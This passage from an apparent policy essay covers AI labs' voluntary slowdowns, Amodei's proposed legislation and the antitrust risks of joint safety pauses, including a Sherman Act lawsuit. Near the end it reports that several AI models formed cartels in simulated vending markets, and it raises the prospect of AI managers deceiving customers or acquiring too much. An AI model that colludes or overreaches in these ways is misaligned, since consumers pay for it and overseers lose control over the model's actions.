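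Anthropic then slowed down alone, delaying pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay shows that a leading firm will sometimes accept a disadvantage without a binding agreement. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

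Amodei also proposed legislation in November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposal's five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. A law would bind American developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Lifland argues that this wouldn't be enough, because making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China.

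David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But Anthropic's support for the law doesn't reveal its motive, because in the payoff table a rule that binds everyone benefits both a firm that sincerely wants restraint and one that wants to burden its rivals.

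Thousands of AI-run shops would find it much harder to negotiate an agreement than a few developers would. The shops might not need one, because many of them will rent models from the same developers. If those developers agreed to train their models not to deceive customers, they could restrain most of the shops at once. The agreement would not cover firms that ran downloadable models from other developers.

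### When restraint looks like a cartel

In the United States, the Sherman Act may forbid such agreements. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering the reasons. Felstead argues that a joint pause in AI development could count as a limit on output. Promises, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also evidence that the companies made an agreement.

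Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but that possible years of litigation could deter companies anyway. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor would be easier to defend, though still risky.

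In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down AI development. The evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs treat both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Whether or not the plaintiffs win, the suit shows that even discussing restraint openly can be legally dangerous.

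AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. The US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration, and in February 2026 it opened an inquiry into possible new guidance (ITIF, 2026, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*). Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring.

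Agreeing with other firms to refuse trade carries its own legal risk, because US courts treat some of these joint refusals, known as group boycotts, as illegal. A firm that decides alone whom to trade with faces less risk. If thousands of shops rented an AI model with the same built-in refusal rule, a court might have to decide whether the shops had made an agreement.

This strictness makes sense because the same payoff table could describe price-fixing, with "charges the agreed price" in place of "keeps the restraint". AI managers that are good at detecting and punishing broken promises would also be good at running cartels, and several models have already formed cartels in simulated vending markets.

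The legal risk depends on which restraint the firms agree to. A promise not to deceive customers should be the easiest to defend, because it mostly repeats existing law and customers benefit from it. A shared rule that a person must approve large decisions is less certain, since it could slow every firm down and raise prices. An agreement to limit expansion is the hardest to defend. If four café chains each promise to open no more than ten shops a year, they are limiting output, even if they do it to stop their AI managers from acquiring too much.
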